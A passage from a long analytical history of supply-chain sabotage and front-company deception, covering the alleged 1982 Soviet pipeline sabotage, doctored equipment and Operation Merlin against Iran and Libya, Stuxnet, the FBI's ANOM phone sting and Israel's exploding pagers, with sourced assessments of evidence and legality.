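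Computers already controlled some Western pipelines by 1982, so sabotage through malicious code was possible in principle. It is much less clear that computers controlled Soviet pipelines. V. D. Zakhmatov, an explosion-safety expert who oversaw safety measures on many Soviet pipelines in the 1980s, says that workers operated most of the equipment by hand and that the automatic controls mainly ran on compressed air.

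On a computer-controlled line, the code would still have had to defeat any separate devices that limited the pressure. Even if it had, Reed's statement that "the welds all blew apart" is hard to accept, because once one weld bursts, gas rushes out and the pressure on nearby welds drops.

Technology experts cited in an Inside Story review of Rid's book go further, saying that a logic bomb would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of 1982. That seems too strong. In 1983 the NSA put a weak cipher into the PX-1000Cr, a pocket-sized message terminal, and the weakness stayed hidden for decades. A mathematical weakness is easier to conceal than an instruction to raise a pipeline's pressure, but Soviet programmers may not have had readable source code for the stolen program.

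The reported size of the explosion tells us little about its cause. According to Oleson, the Air Force's intelligence chief estimated it at three kilotons, the energy of 3,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 12.6 trillion joules. Burning a kilogram of natural gas releases about 50 million joules, and

12,600,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000 ≈ 250,000.

So 250 tonnes of gas would be enough. The largest Soviet pipelines were 1.4 metres wide and worked at about 75 atmospheres, so each metre held around 90 kilograms of gas, and less than three kilometres of pipe would hold that much. Gas that escapes in open country mostly burns instead of detonating, so it would release this energy over minutes or hours, without the blast of a bomb. An ordinary rupture could have produced a fire that alarmed people monitoring infrared satellites, and it would have looked the same whether bad welding or bad software had caused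 it.

Most likely, American satellites saw a real pipeline fire in 1982 and someone, then or later, attributed it to the sabotage programme. A doctored turbine or controller could still have caused a smaller failure.

Satellite and air-defence logs would show whether and when there was a fire, and the Soviet gas ministry's accident reports would show where it was and what investigators found. Even if a satellite image matched a Soviet accident report perfectly, the cause would remain open. Proving sabotage would also require the CIA's file on the software, the Canadian company's records, or a copy of the program itself.

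### "Never detected"

Weiss and Reed both praised the programme, but for contradictory reasons. Weiss wrote that it "was never detected". Reed wrote that the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer tell which of their equipment was sound. According to Oleson, Reed also said that a Soviet minister had concluded that the technology was sabotaged.

It is unclear how Weiss could have known. Vetrov had been the Americans' best source on Directorate T, and his job was to evaluate what Line X brought home. He could have reported whether Soviet experts were accepting the doctored goods if he had stayed in place, but he was in jail by the end of February 1982, before the first of them arrived. The CIA may have had other sources. Without one, it could say only that it had seen no sign of detection. It would not have known whether the Soviets had installed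 a chip or had tested it and thrown it away.

Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that his service thoroughly checked its secret purchases. He didn't say what the checks found. An inspector who rejected a bad chip might have blamed poor manufacturing or a dishonest middleman rather than sabotage.

The KGB did learn of the leak. Kostin and Raynaud concluded that a mole had given it clues that its material was reaching Washington, and the expulsions of 1983 made the leak obvious. Oleson, relying on an online documentary, adds that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, warned the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it false shuttle data. He dates this to around Vetrov's disappearance, but Ames only began spying in 1985. By 1986 anyone in Moscow could read about the programme in Aviation Week. The claim "never detected" can therefore be true only of the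 short period when detection mattered most, and nobody has published evidence from the Soviet side for that period.

Weiss argued that this was a rare operation "that would succeed even if compromised", because if the KGB found out, a suspicious Soviet leadership would question and reject everything Line X had collected, including the genuine goods. In the version that French published, the Soviets would have to "test and retest each recalcitrant unit" while officials blamed one another.

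The argument has some force, because a few proven fakes could make a factory that depends on stolen parts doubt thousands of good ones. Safire claimed that such doubts led thousands of Soviet technicians and scientists to stop or delay their work, but he offered no evidence. The effect depends on how easily engineers can sort good items from bad ones. They can check a drawing against physics and a chip against its specification, but a quick test would miss a fault that appears only after months of use.

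Weiss also left out the risks of discovery. In January 1982 Vetrov was still free and passing documents to the French. If the KGB had noticed that faulty goods matched its secret list of requirements, it would have looked for whoever had leaked the list, and only a few people had access to it. Discovery could have led to the death of Vetrov, the source on whom the whole plan depended. The plan also put at risk Soviet workers near any machinery that failed and the gas supply that allied countries were counting on.

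The CIA could have made the Soviets distrust what they had stolen by doctoring only a few items, or none, and letting the KGB hear that it had doctored many. Any American hints about widespread sabotage would have been useful whether or not they were true, so press reports from the 1980s, some of which Weiss later cited, are poor evidence of how much sabotage took place.

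## Sabotaged parts and plans in the Iranian and Libyan nuclear programmes

By the late 1990s Iran and Libya were buying uranium-enrichment equipment from smugglers because export controls kept them from buying it openly. This let the CIA repeat what it had reportedly done to the Soviet Union, which was to let a buyer acquire goods that would fail. There is more public evidence about these operations than about the Soviet one. International inspectors examined equipment in both countries, CIA officers testified in court about flawed weapon plans, and anyone could study the sabotage software that spread beyond an Iranian plant.

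### Why the buyers needed smugglers

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine raises it only slightly, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in groups called cascades.

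The rotors spin in a vacuum, so the plant needs good vacuum pumps. It also needs a steady power supply and precisely made parts, because a rotor can tear itself apart at high speed. Few companies made this equipment in the 1990s, and most of them were in countries that restricted its export.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and then sold the technology abroad. President Bush (2004) described how his network operated in *Remarks at the National Defense University*. Khan's deputy, B. S. A. Tahir, used a computer company in Dubai as cover. He ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, had them shipped to Dubai and sent them on to customers, along with goods that agents in Europe had bought under false pretences. Iran's most widely used centrifuge, the IR-1, came from a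 Khan design, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*. Libya began receiving parts from the network in 1997.

This relabelling and reshipping hid the origin of the goods from both export officials and customers. A Libyan engineer who received a German pump from Dubai had no reliable way to find out where it had been.

### The Tinners and the vacuum pumps

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum equipment, had done business with Khan since the 1970s. His sons Urs and Marco joined him, and Urs worked at the Malaysian factory. The CIA reportedly recruited Urs around 2000 and his father and brother later. Lewis (2006) lists the German magazine articles from early 2005 that first linked Urs to American intelligence. Urs said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had helped the CIA. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2012) puts the family's pay at $10 million, a figure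 that comes from press reports.

There is good evidence that the Tinners informed on the network, but it is much less certain that they delivered sabotaged goods. In November 2005 the German magazine Focus reported that seven vacuum pumps from the manufacturer Pfeiffer, sold to American national laboratories in 2000, had ended up in Iran and Libya. The New York Times reported in August 2008 that the laboratories had altered the pumps. A later article in The New Republic connected the pumps to the Tinners and cited David Albright, the head of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The institute published a correction, *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*, in which it wrote that neither it nor Albright knew whether the family had moved the pumps. It added that the Tinners' role had often been exaggerated, "often with their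 encouragement", because they hoped to avoid prosecution in Switzerland.

The account of how the pumps got from American laboratories to Iran and Libya comes from press reports and an official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The official told the institute that one pump had reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz through a Dubai trading company. The claim that the pumps were altered comes from unnamed officials, and the Tinners are only alleged to have helped deliver them.

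The pumps probably did little damage. Libya never had a working enrichment plant for a faulty pump to disrupt, and apparently only one of the seven pumps reached Natanz. The information the Tinners supplied was more valuable, but the CIA could keep receiving it only while the network kept selling genuine centrifuge parts. Collins and Frantz argue in *Fallout* that the agency had already ignored Khan's sales for more than 25 years and that Bush's claim of victory hid this failure.

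### The power supplies at Natanz

In January 2007 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in an interview that about 50 centrifuges at Natanz had exploded one night the previous year. He said that his engineers had traced the failure to "manipulated" power supplies imported through Turkey, and that they had since begun checking imported equipment. The New York Times, again citing unnamed officials, later linked these power supplies to Turkish businessmen in Khan's network and to the CIA's sabotage.

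Aghazadeh's statement is a participant's account of the explosion, but it is weaker evidence of sabotage. Iran's centrifuges often broke down without sabotage, and an official whose centrifuges had just been destroyed would rather blame foreign agents than his own engineers. Nobody outside Iran has examined the power supplies.

Evyatar gave a different account in the Jerusalem Post in 2010. *Smoke, Mirrors, Cloaks and Daggers* attributed an explosion at Natanz in April 2006 to tiny explosive devices attached to the centrifuges. It also said that thousands of centrifuges were already running there, but Iran was then operating a single cascade of 164. This mistake makes the story less credible than Aghazadeh's, though both accounts say that centrifuges were wrecked at Natanz in 2006.

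### The BBC China and Libya's renunciation

In 2003 American and British intelligence officers identified a shipment of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. They followed it to Dubai, where workers loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship after it passed through the Suez Canal that October and found several 40-foot containers of parts, recorded on the cargo list as used machinery. Urs Tinner has said he tipped off the Americans.

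In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Bush said that the Americans and British had used the seizure as evidence when they confronted Libyan officials, but he also said that talks about ending the programmes were already under way before the seizure. It may have hastened Libya's decision, but it cannot have started the negotiations.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA* reports that the search missed another container of advanced centrifuge parts on the same ship. Libya also told inspectors that some parts it had ordered never arrived. An American official said that Khan's suppliers might have cheated the Libyans, the goods might have gone back to the sender, or someone else might have them. A faulty part from such suppliers, or from the middlemen who served the KGB, might be the result of ordinary fraud rather than sabotage.

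Libya gave inspectors prompt access to its sites and equipment, which let them trace many of the network's deals. They also had to determine where traces of enriched uranium on some of the equipment came from, and the IAEA (2008) was still reporting on the investigation four years later. An intelligence service that seizes a shipment and persuades the customer to disarm can no longer send that customer faulty goods, but it gets to see everything the customer bought.

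### The files that Switzerland destroyed

Swiss prosecutors were investigating the Tinners for supplying Libya. The case files could have shown what the CIA had asked the family to do. In November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered the files' destruction, and President Pascal Couchepin announced it in May 2008. He said the files contained detailed plans for nuclear weapons, which must not reach terrorists or an unauthorised state.

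That was a serious reason, because the network had been selling weapon designs, but it did not require the government to destroy everything, including papers about the CIA. GPDel, the parliamentary body that later investigated Crypto AG, criticised the decision in a January 2009 report. Later that year the government disclosed that prosecutors still had copies of some of the files. The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012, and their sentences sent none of them back to prison.

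The Institute for Science and International Security described the American intervention in Switzerland as "muddled". In its view, the affair exposed far more of the secret operation than a quiet guilty plea would have, and tipped off Iran about sabotaged equipment. But Iran already had suspicions. Focus had reported on the pumps in 2005, and Aghazadeh had spoken publicly about the power supplies ten months before the Swiss government ordered the destruction.

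### Operation Merlin

The CIA also tried to mislead Iran about weapon design through Operation Merlin, a plan to pass it faulty drawings of a firing set, the part of a nuclear weapon that triggers its explosives. The journalist James Risen revealed the operation in his book *State of War* in January 2006, and the government prosecuted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, as his source. Sterling's trial in January 2015 produced far better evidence than exists for the pumps, including declassified CIA cables and testimony from the people who ran the operation.

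According to Wheeler, in *Leak trial of CIA whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*, work on the flawed design began in the summer of 1996. A national laboratory spent nine months reconstructing a working design from what a Russian source had told the CIA, then eight months adding flaws and testing them. Another team of American experts reviewed the result until May 1998. Approvals then took more than a year.

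The CIA chose a Russian engineer, codenamed Merlin, to deliver the plans. He had worked at the Soviet weapons centre Arzamas-16 and then moved to the United States. He would pose as a scientist selling secrets and give the Iranians an incomplete set of drawings for free. They would have to contact him and pay for the rest. The CIA told Merlin that the drawings were incomplete but not that they contained deliberate errors.

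Merlin noticed a problem as soon as he saw the drawings. "It's fake. It will not work. Some parts are missing," he recalled telling his handlers, according to an FBI report quoted in Middle East Eye's *Operation Merlin*. The handlers replied that the gap was intentional. Gareth Porter, who wrote the article and is a strong critic of the operation, concluded from the cables that the handlers had not known about this particular gap until Merlin pointed it out. The parts list was also in English, which was odd for drawings that supposedly came from a Russian laboratory.

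AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* describes the delivery in Vienna in early 2000. Merlin had trouble finding Iran's mission to the IAEA, and nobody answered the door when he got there. He pushed the envelope into the mailbox and covered it with a newspaper. He had been told to leave an American address but thought it would look suspicious, so he left an email address instead. The Iranians never replied, but the CIA sent a cable titled "Iranians Take the Initial Bait" because it believed the mission had forwarded the package to Tehran.

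Risen wrote that Merlin had warned the Iranians of the flaws in a letter of his own. Walter Pincus of The Washington Post replied during the trial that the letter had been part of the CIA's plan, and cited an agency memo from January 2000 containing a nearly identical draft. Wheeler disputed this in emptywheel's *Walter Pincus' Great Intelligence Work* (2015). Merlin had printed the final letter in Vienna, destroyed the disk and added a handwritten note, so the CIA had no copy of what he left, and only Merlin and the Iranians know whether he changed anything. The draft still shows that Risen was probably wrong to treat the letter's main contents as Merlin's own idea.

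### Whether Iran could have learned from the plans

The Foreign Policy Association quotes Risen's main objection, that Iranian scientists might "extract valuable information from the blueprints while ignoring the flaws". According to Dawn's *Book reveals botched plot* (2006), he also claimed that the errors were rudimentary and that sophisticated Russian scientists could easily have fixed them.

The objection reflects a problem with any planted design. Nobody would spend years on obvious nonsense, so the saboteur has to start from a nearly working design, and making the drawings more convincing means including more true information.

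The government answered that the flaws were numerous and well hidden. Walter C., a retired engineer from the laboratory, testified that the reviewers had found only about 25% of them, according to Courthouse News. He said that Iran's less experienced scientists could never have built a working weapon from the plans, and that his team had followed one principle, "Do no harm". Prosecutors added in the *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015) that senior officials had vetted and approved the programme. They also cited the testimony of Condoleezza Rice, who as national security adviser had regarded it as one of the few ways to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

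But Wheeler, who attended the trial, reported that the same reviewers had built something workable from the plans in five months. In her other article she put the delay at three months. The court heard that there were dozens of errors. If there were 40, the reviewers found only 10 of them and still got a result. Either many of the errors they missed did not matter much, or they replaced faulty parts of the design with ones they knew would work, as a competent recipient would, without noticing every fault.

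The review therefore supports both sides. It shows that hidden flaws did not stop people who already knew how to build such a device, but they had little to learn from the drawings. Iran's engineers would have found it harder to repair the design, but might have gained more if they succeeded. The CIA also could not be sure that Iran's engineers would work alone. In 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert who had worked in another country's weapons programme had helped Iran between about 1996 and 2002.

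"Do no harm" was thus a judgment about the Iranians' competence, which the CIA knew little about. Porter goes further and calls the operation pointless, because the agency did not claim that Iran had a weapons programme when planning began. That seems too strong. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run such a programme until the autumn of 2003, so there was probably something to disrupt when Merlin went to Vienna.

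There is no public evidence that the drawings helped or delayed Iran. Bob S., the CIA officer who oversaw the operation, testified that Iranian engineers might have needed three to five years to study them, and that Risen's book had "made all of our efforts for naught". The book appeared almost six years after the delivery. By then the CIA had used Merlin to approach other countries, and a cable from March 2003 describes a renewed attempt to interest Iran.

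Planted weapon plans could also mislead inspectors, who might later find them and take them as evidence of a weapons programme. After the trial, Common Dreams (2015) cited a Bloomberg report that the IAEA would probably re-examine the intelligence it had received about Iran. Inspectors would need to know which documents the CIA had forged, but the CIA could not reveal this without ending the operation.

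Sterling denied being Risen's source, but the jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court vacated one count in 2017. In that ruling, *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling*, Judge Diaz (2017) described the programme as passing "realistic but ultimately flawed nuclear plans" to Iran.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, did similar damage by taking over the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz. Zero Day's *Going Nuclear* describes a version from 2007 that interfered with the flow of gas and another from 2009 and 2010 that changed the centrifuges' speed. During the sabotage, Stuxnet showed operators readings recorded during normal operation. Staff saw centrifuges failing, but their instruments gave them no reason to suspect the control system.

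Outsiders have the software, so there is no doubt about what it was designed to do. Its origin is less certain. Former officials have told journalists that the United States and Israel created it, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

The control computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so someone had to carry Stuxnet in. Analysts at the security company Symantec traced the spread of its later version to five organisations in Iran, and other researchers identified several of them as industrial suppliers. The suppliers' employees could have unknowingly brought it into the plant on an infected laptop or memory stick. The attackers would then not have needed an agent inside, because the suppliers' computers were easier to infect than the plant's. This would also explain how Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz, since the same companies worked for other customers.

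The earlier version spread much less easily and probably needed someone with physical access. In 2019 two journalists reported that a mechanic working for a front company had brought it in for the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. They believed he was Iranian. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* reports that in January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant instead named him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer based in Dubai and married to an Iranian. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) adds that neither van Sabben nor the AIVD reportedly knew exactly what the operation involved. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in 2009.

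The newspaper's investigation also suggested that the software had arrived on a water pump. OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* notes that the exact method remains unclear. A simple pump has nowhere to store software, though a pump with an electronic controller might. In IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet*, Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, said only that van Sabben had "possibly" brought it in on a memory stick or a pump. The newspaper's report led to a dispute in the Netherlands over whether the intelligence services had properly informed ministers and parliament. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the services are unlikely to have acted independently.

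Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when the later version was active and van Sabben was already dead. Some accounts of his mission also credit him with the loss of those machines, but the dates do not fit.

### How much time the sabotage gained

The figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Iran had removed and replaced about that many, which implied that they had broken. This was more breakage than usual, so the paper considers Stuxnet a possible cause but does not claim to prove it.

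Estimates of the resulting delay differ widely. The Iran Primer's *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran* puts it at "months". The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal American government estimates ranged from 18 months to two years, while other experts were more sceptical. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the attack had achieved very little, because Iran's enrichment capacity grew during that period.

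A rough calculation supports the lower estimates. Natanz had about 8,700 centrifuges installed in November 2009. If 1,000 of them stood idle for six months, or 183 days, the plant would lose

1,000 ÷ 8,700 × 183 ≈ 21 days

of full output. Many of the installed machines were not yet in use, however. Measured against the roughly 4,900 that were enriching uranium in mid-2009, the loss comes to about 37 days. To reach 18 months, one has to assume that the attack also slowed the installation of new machines, for example because engineers spent months looking for a fault that their instruments did not show. That is plausible, but only Iranian records could show how long they spent.

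The effect of the altered pumps and power supplies is even harder to estimate. Losing fifty centrifuges was a large setback while Iran was running a cascade of 164, but it would soon have thousands. Iran also responded by making more of its own parts. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that most countries can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, sabotaged imports can delay a determined government only until it learns to make the parts itself. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) reports that by December 2023 Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons if it were enriched a little further.

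Iran has continued to report sabotaged imports. In a January 2025 interview, Vice President Mohammad Javad Zarif said that his colleagues had bought a centrifuge platform for the atomic energy organisation and found explosives inside it, according to Israel Hayom's *Pager style Iran claims Israel rigged nuclear centrifuges* (2025). He did not say when this happened. JNS's *Iran claims Israel rigged uranium centrifuges with explosives* notes that the outlet that translated the interview has links to the Iranian opposition. No photograph or inspection report supports the claim, but four months earlier thousands of pagers containing explosives had blown up in Lebanon.

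## Later front companies: the ANOM phones and Hezbollah's pagers

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, thought it had bought those pagers from a licensed supplier of a Taiwanese brand. Officials later told reporters that Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, had overseen the pagers' production and hidden behind front companies, much as the CIA had hidden behind Crypto AG's trustees. Between 2018 and 2021 American and Australian police used a similar deception against organised crime, with an encrypted phone called ANOM, and in both cases the operators chose when to end it.

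### A phone company for criminals

In 2017 the FBI's San Diego office began investigating Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers. The phones could not make normal calls or browse the internet, and a six-month subscription cost $1,500 to $2,000. The company collapsed in March 2018, when police arrested its chief executive.

According to an FBI agent's sworn statement, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Cheviron, 2021), a distributor who had sold phones for Phantom Secure and a rival, Sky Global, then offered the FBI a new encrypted phone, ANOM. The distributor had put a lot of money into developing it and, facing criminal charges, hoped the offer would lead to a shorter sentence. The FBI paid this informant $120,000, plus almost $60,000 in expenses.

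Buyers could get such a phone only through an introduction to a distributor, who often vetted them to keep the police out. The informant already knew the distributors, and in October 2018 offered ANOM to three who had worked for Phantom Secure and had criminal connections, mainly in Australia. They saw a chance to make a fortune and agreed. The FBI also manipulated well-known criminals into making the phones popular, according to American University.

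The distributors did much of the FBI's selling without knowing it. They advertised ANOM as "Built by criminals for criminals", and one told other sellers about weaknesses in competing phones. The vetting also protected the FBI, because customers judged the phone by its seller, who believed in it.

The loss of rival services helped ANOM even more. Demand rose after European police announced in July 2020 that they had broken into EncroChat, another encrypted phone service. In March 2021 a grand jury in San Diego indicted Sky Global's chief executive, and that service shut down too. ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users before the indictment to almost 9,000 by mid-May. The CIA and the NSA had struggled to control Crypto AG's rival Gretag, but American prosecutors could simply close ANOM's competitor. Cheviron calls the growth a direct result of the charges but does not claim that prosecutors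 brought them for that purpose.

### How the copies reached the FBI

The FBI, the Australian Federal Police and the informant built a master key into ANOM's encryption, which let them decrypt every message. When someone outside the United States sent a message, the system sent a hidden copy to a server that was also outside the country. That server removed the informant's encryption and immediately applied the FBI's. The copy then went to a second, FBI-owned server, where agents could read it.

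Legal limits complicated the FBI's access to the messages. The Australians tested about fifty phones under a court order that let them read the messages but not share them with foreign partners. The FBI had no approval to read them itself and, as 404 Media's *Revealed* explains, might have needed a separate order for every user. So it found a third country whose police would get a court order, copy the server there and send the data to San Diego under a legal assistance treaty.

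The deliveries began in October 2019 and arrived every Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The third country did not read the messages before passing them on. The FBI excluded phones in the United States, where there were about 15 users, and the Australians agreed to monitor those phones for threats to life.

### What the operation produced

The police ended the operation on 7 June 2021, the day the third country's court order was due to expire. They had renewed the order before, so the expiry alone doesn't explain the decision. Reports the next day, including one by the Boston broadcaster GBH (2021), listed more than 800 arrests and seizures of over 8 tons of cocaine, 22 tons of cannabis and $48 million. The American prosecutors' count of just over 500 arrests covers only the final raids. Courthouse News gives both numbers, with at least 500 of the 800 arrests in the last 24 hours.

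By February 2025 the total had reached about 1,200, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California in *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*. The office put the network's final size at more than 12,000 phones in 100 countries and the number of messages at more than 27 million. It also credited the operation with preventing over 150 threats to life, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

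Cheviron believed that people used the phones only for crime, but he had read only some of the messages. The FBI also saw only part of its targets' business, because some traffickers arranged shipments on ANOM and discussed the money on a different brand of phone.

Prosecutors in San Diego charged 17 people with distributing ANOM. Other countries had extradited eight of them by early 2025, and all eight pleaded guilty. Some admitted obstructing justice by remotely wiping phones that police had seized. Remote wiping was a feature of the ANOM service, which the FBI was secretly running.

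### What the courts decided

Courts in the United States, Australia and Germany have let prosecutors use the messages. In San Diego, defence lawyers argued that the American government had no right to police foreigners abroad. Judge Sammartino ruled for the prosecution in September 2024, as Criminal Legal News reports. The court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, did not apply to these defendants. The ruling therefore leaves largely open whether the FBI could have read Americans' messages in the same way.

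Australian police charged 392 people, according to the news agency AAP. Two of them argued that officers had illegally intercepted messages in transit. The South Australian Court of Appeal rejected that argument in June 2024, but on 7 November the High Court, the country's highest, agreed to hear their appeal. Two weeks later the government introduced a bill to settle the question in its favour, and parliament passed it on 28 November, according to AUSPUBLAW's *AN0M in the High Court*. The *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Act 2024* declares that police did not intercept the messages in transit. Its stated aim is to "support public trust and confidence" in applying surveillance law to newer technologies.

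The two men then also challenged the new law. On 8 October 2025 the High Court unanimously upheld it and cancelled their appeal, which no longer had any purpose. The High Court of Australia's summary, *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025), shows that the court never decided whether ANOM had involved illegal interception, although GovTech Review's *Encrypted apps, AI, and cloud surveillance in policing* describes the outcome as an endorsement of the lower court's approach. Several other defendants later pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial.

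The German courts had to judge evidence from a country whose name they did not know. On 9 January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice allowed the ANOM messages as evidence. It reasoned that merely buying one of the phones justified suspicion because of its price and the criminal network that sold it, according to a press release quoted by the detectives' association BDK. Later that month it rejected another convicted man's objections, citing the same ruling, according to BVerfG (2025). On 23 September the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up a complaint, saying that German courts may assume another state has followed the rule of law until facts show otherwise.

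Six days later, two days before the court published its decision, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported such facts. The third country was Lithuania, as 404 Media had already reported, and the newspaper had seen the secret court order of 3 October 2019. *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* (Althaus and Samek, 2025) reports that the judge in Vilnius had authorised police to copy "a server" without knowing that Lithuanian police had rented it for the FBI. LRT's *FBI-run encrypted phone data was stored on server in Lithuania* (2025) adds that an early draft of the American request had disclosed the FBI's control. Leaked emails suggest that Lithuanian officials advised leaving that disclosure out.

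The FBI maintains that it acted lawfully. Althaus and Samek, both lawyers, object that the German rule requires defendants to disprove the legality of a procedure that the authorities keep secret. Journalists have now seen evidence, but a defence lawyer can't easily make Lithuania hand over the file or force the judge to testify. The secrecy was already weakening before the constitutional court ruled, since the San Diego prosecutors had listed the Lithuanian Criminal Police Bureau among the investigating agencies in February 2025.

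### The radios and the pagers

Most of what the public knows about Israel's operation comes from anonymous officials. They told The Washington Post (2024) that Mossad began getting two-way radios with hidden explosives into Lebanon in 2015. The radios also gave Israel complete access to Hezbollah's communications over them, and for nine years Israel used them only to listen.

Mossad had the idea for the pagers in 2022. Hezbollah's leaders feared that Israel could track ordinary mobile phones and listen through them, and pagers seemed to avoid both dangers. They would not have bought them from Israel or one of its allies. In 2023 a saleswoman whom Hezbollah trusted offered them the AR924, a rugged pager with the Taiwanese brand name Apollo. She had once represented the Taiwanese manufacturer in the Middle East, and according to officials she didn't know that Mossad was involved. Hezbollah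 bought 5,000 and began handing them out in February 2024.

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company. Its founder said he had licensed the name for a fee to BAC Consulting, a Hungarian company, and that BAC had designed and made the pagers. BAC's chief executive denied making them. Fortune (2024) reported that the German broadcaster DW visited BAC's address in Budapest and found a sheet of paper printed with the company's name. L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon* reports that The New York Times identified BAC as an Israeli front company, along with two others that hid the pagers' real makers.

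On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers across Lebanon and Syria alerted their users to an encrypted message. Some exploded when the users pressed the buttons to read it, and others exploded by remote command less than a minute later. Hundreds of the radios blew up the next day.

The explosions killed at least 37 people in Lebanon, including two children, and injured more than 3,400. Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave these figures to the Security Council in *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security*. Lebanon (2024) later put the death toll at around 40 in a paper for a disarmament meeting. Amnesty International (2024) counted at least four civilians among 37 dead, and UN experts quoted by OHCHR (2024), the UN human rights office, said the dead included medical staff. About 500 people suffered severe eye injuries.

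Officials quoted by the Post said the pagers killed or maimed as many as 3,000 Hezbollah members, most of them behind the front lines. That would be a large majority of the victims, but the officials could not say how many civilians were hurt.

### Why inspection failed

Israeli officials believe that Hezbollah took some of the pagers apart and may have X-rayed them. The designers had hidden the explosive so well that even someone who opened a pager was very unlikely to notice it. This is the attackers' account, and they may want it to sound impressive, but thousands of people did carry the pagers for months.

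The pagers also worked, so testing whether they received messages would not have revealed the sabotage. The AR924 was bulkier than an ordinary pager, which might have seemed odd, but the saleswoman said the extra bulk allowed for better battery life.

Comparing the pager with a genuine one, as Soviet engineers could sometimes do with a stolen chip, would not have helped much either. If BAC designed the AR924, as Gold Apollo's founder said, there may have been no unsabotaged version. An inspector who opened two pagers from the shipment would have found that they matched.

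Hezbollah might have learned more by investigating the supplier. Questioning the saleswoman would have been useless if she knew nothing, and Gold Apollo could truthfully have confirmed the licence. But someone who went to Budapest looking for a factory would have found only the sheet of paper. That would have been a reason for suspicion but not proof, since plenty of honest companies also outsource manufacturing.

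### The legal dispute

Israel did not admit responsibility at first. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Danny Danon, blamed Iran and Hezbollah for the conflict (ABC News, *Weaponizing ordinary devices violates international law, United Nations rights chief says*). He also criticised Lebanon's foreign minister for never mentioning Hezbollah (the Jersey Evening Post's version of the same report, *Weaponising ordinary devices violates international law, UN rights chief says*). By November 2024, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was claiming the operation as a success, and an analyst quoted by China Daily that month referred to an admission by him. Others have made the legal arguments for Israel, including two Israeli law professors, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, whose *Well, it Depends* (Lieber Institute, 2024) sets out a detailed defence.

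Israel and Lebanon have both joined Amended Protocol II, a treaty that restricts mines and booby-traps. Israel issued a declaration limiting the conflicts the treaty covers for it, but Opinio Juris' *Is it Cake?* (2024) argues that the treaty still applies. Article 7(2) bans booby-traps and certain other devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are designed and built to contain explosives. William Boothby, a retired air commodore, applies the article to the pagers in the Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law*. Giacomo's *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (2024) reports that Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group saw a "strong basis to conclude" that Israel had violated the article.

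Cohen and Shany answer that the pagers may not fit the treaty's definitions. A booby-trap goes off when a person disturbs an object or does something that seems safe, but a remote command set off many of the pagers. The treaty's "other devices" can be remotely controlled, but only count if someone placed them by hand, and the pagers probably arrived by ordinary shipping. The law professor Laurie Blank, quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?*, considered the attack "most likely lawful" and doubted that the booby-trap rules applied if the pagers themselves were the target.

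Cohen and Shany also argue that the ban covers only objects with no military use. They found an early draft, submitted by four countries, that explicitly exempted military equipment. But the adopted article has no such exemption, so the other negotiators may have rejected it. According to Just Security, the American military's legal manual gives exploding communications headsets from the Second World War as an example of a banned booby-trap. If a headset counts, it is hard to see why a pager wouldn't. The critics have the better argument here, at least about the pagers that exploded when someone pressed a button to read a message.

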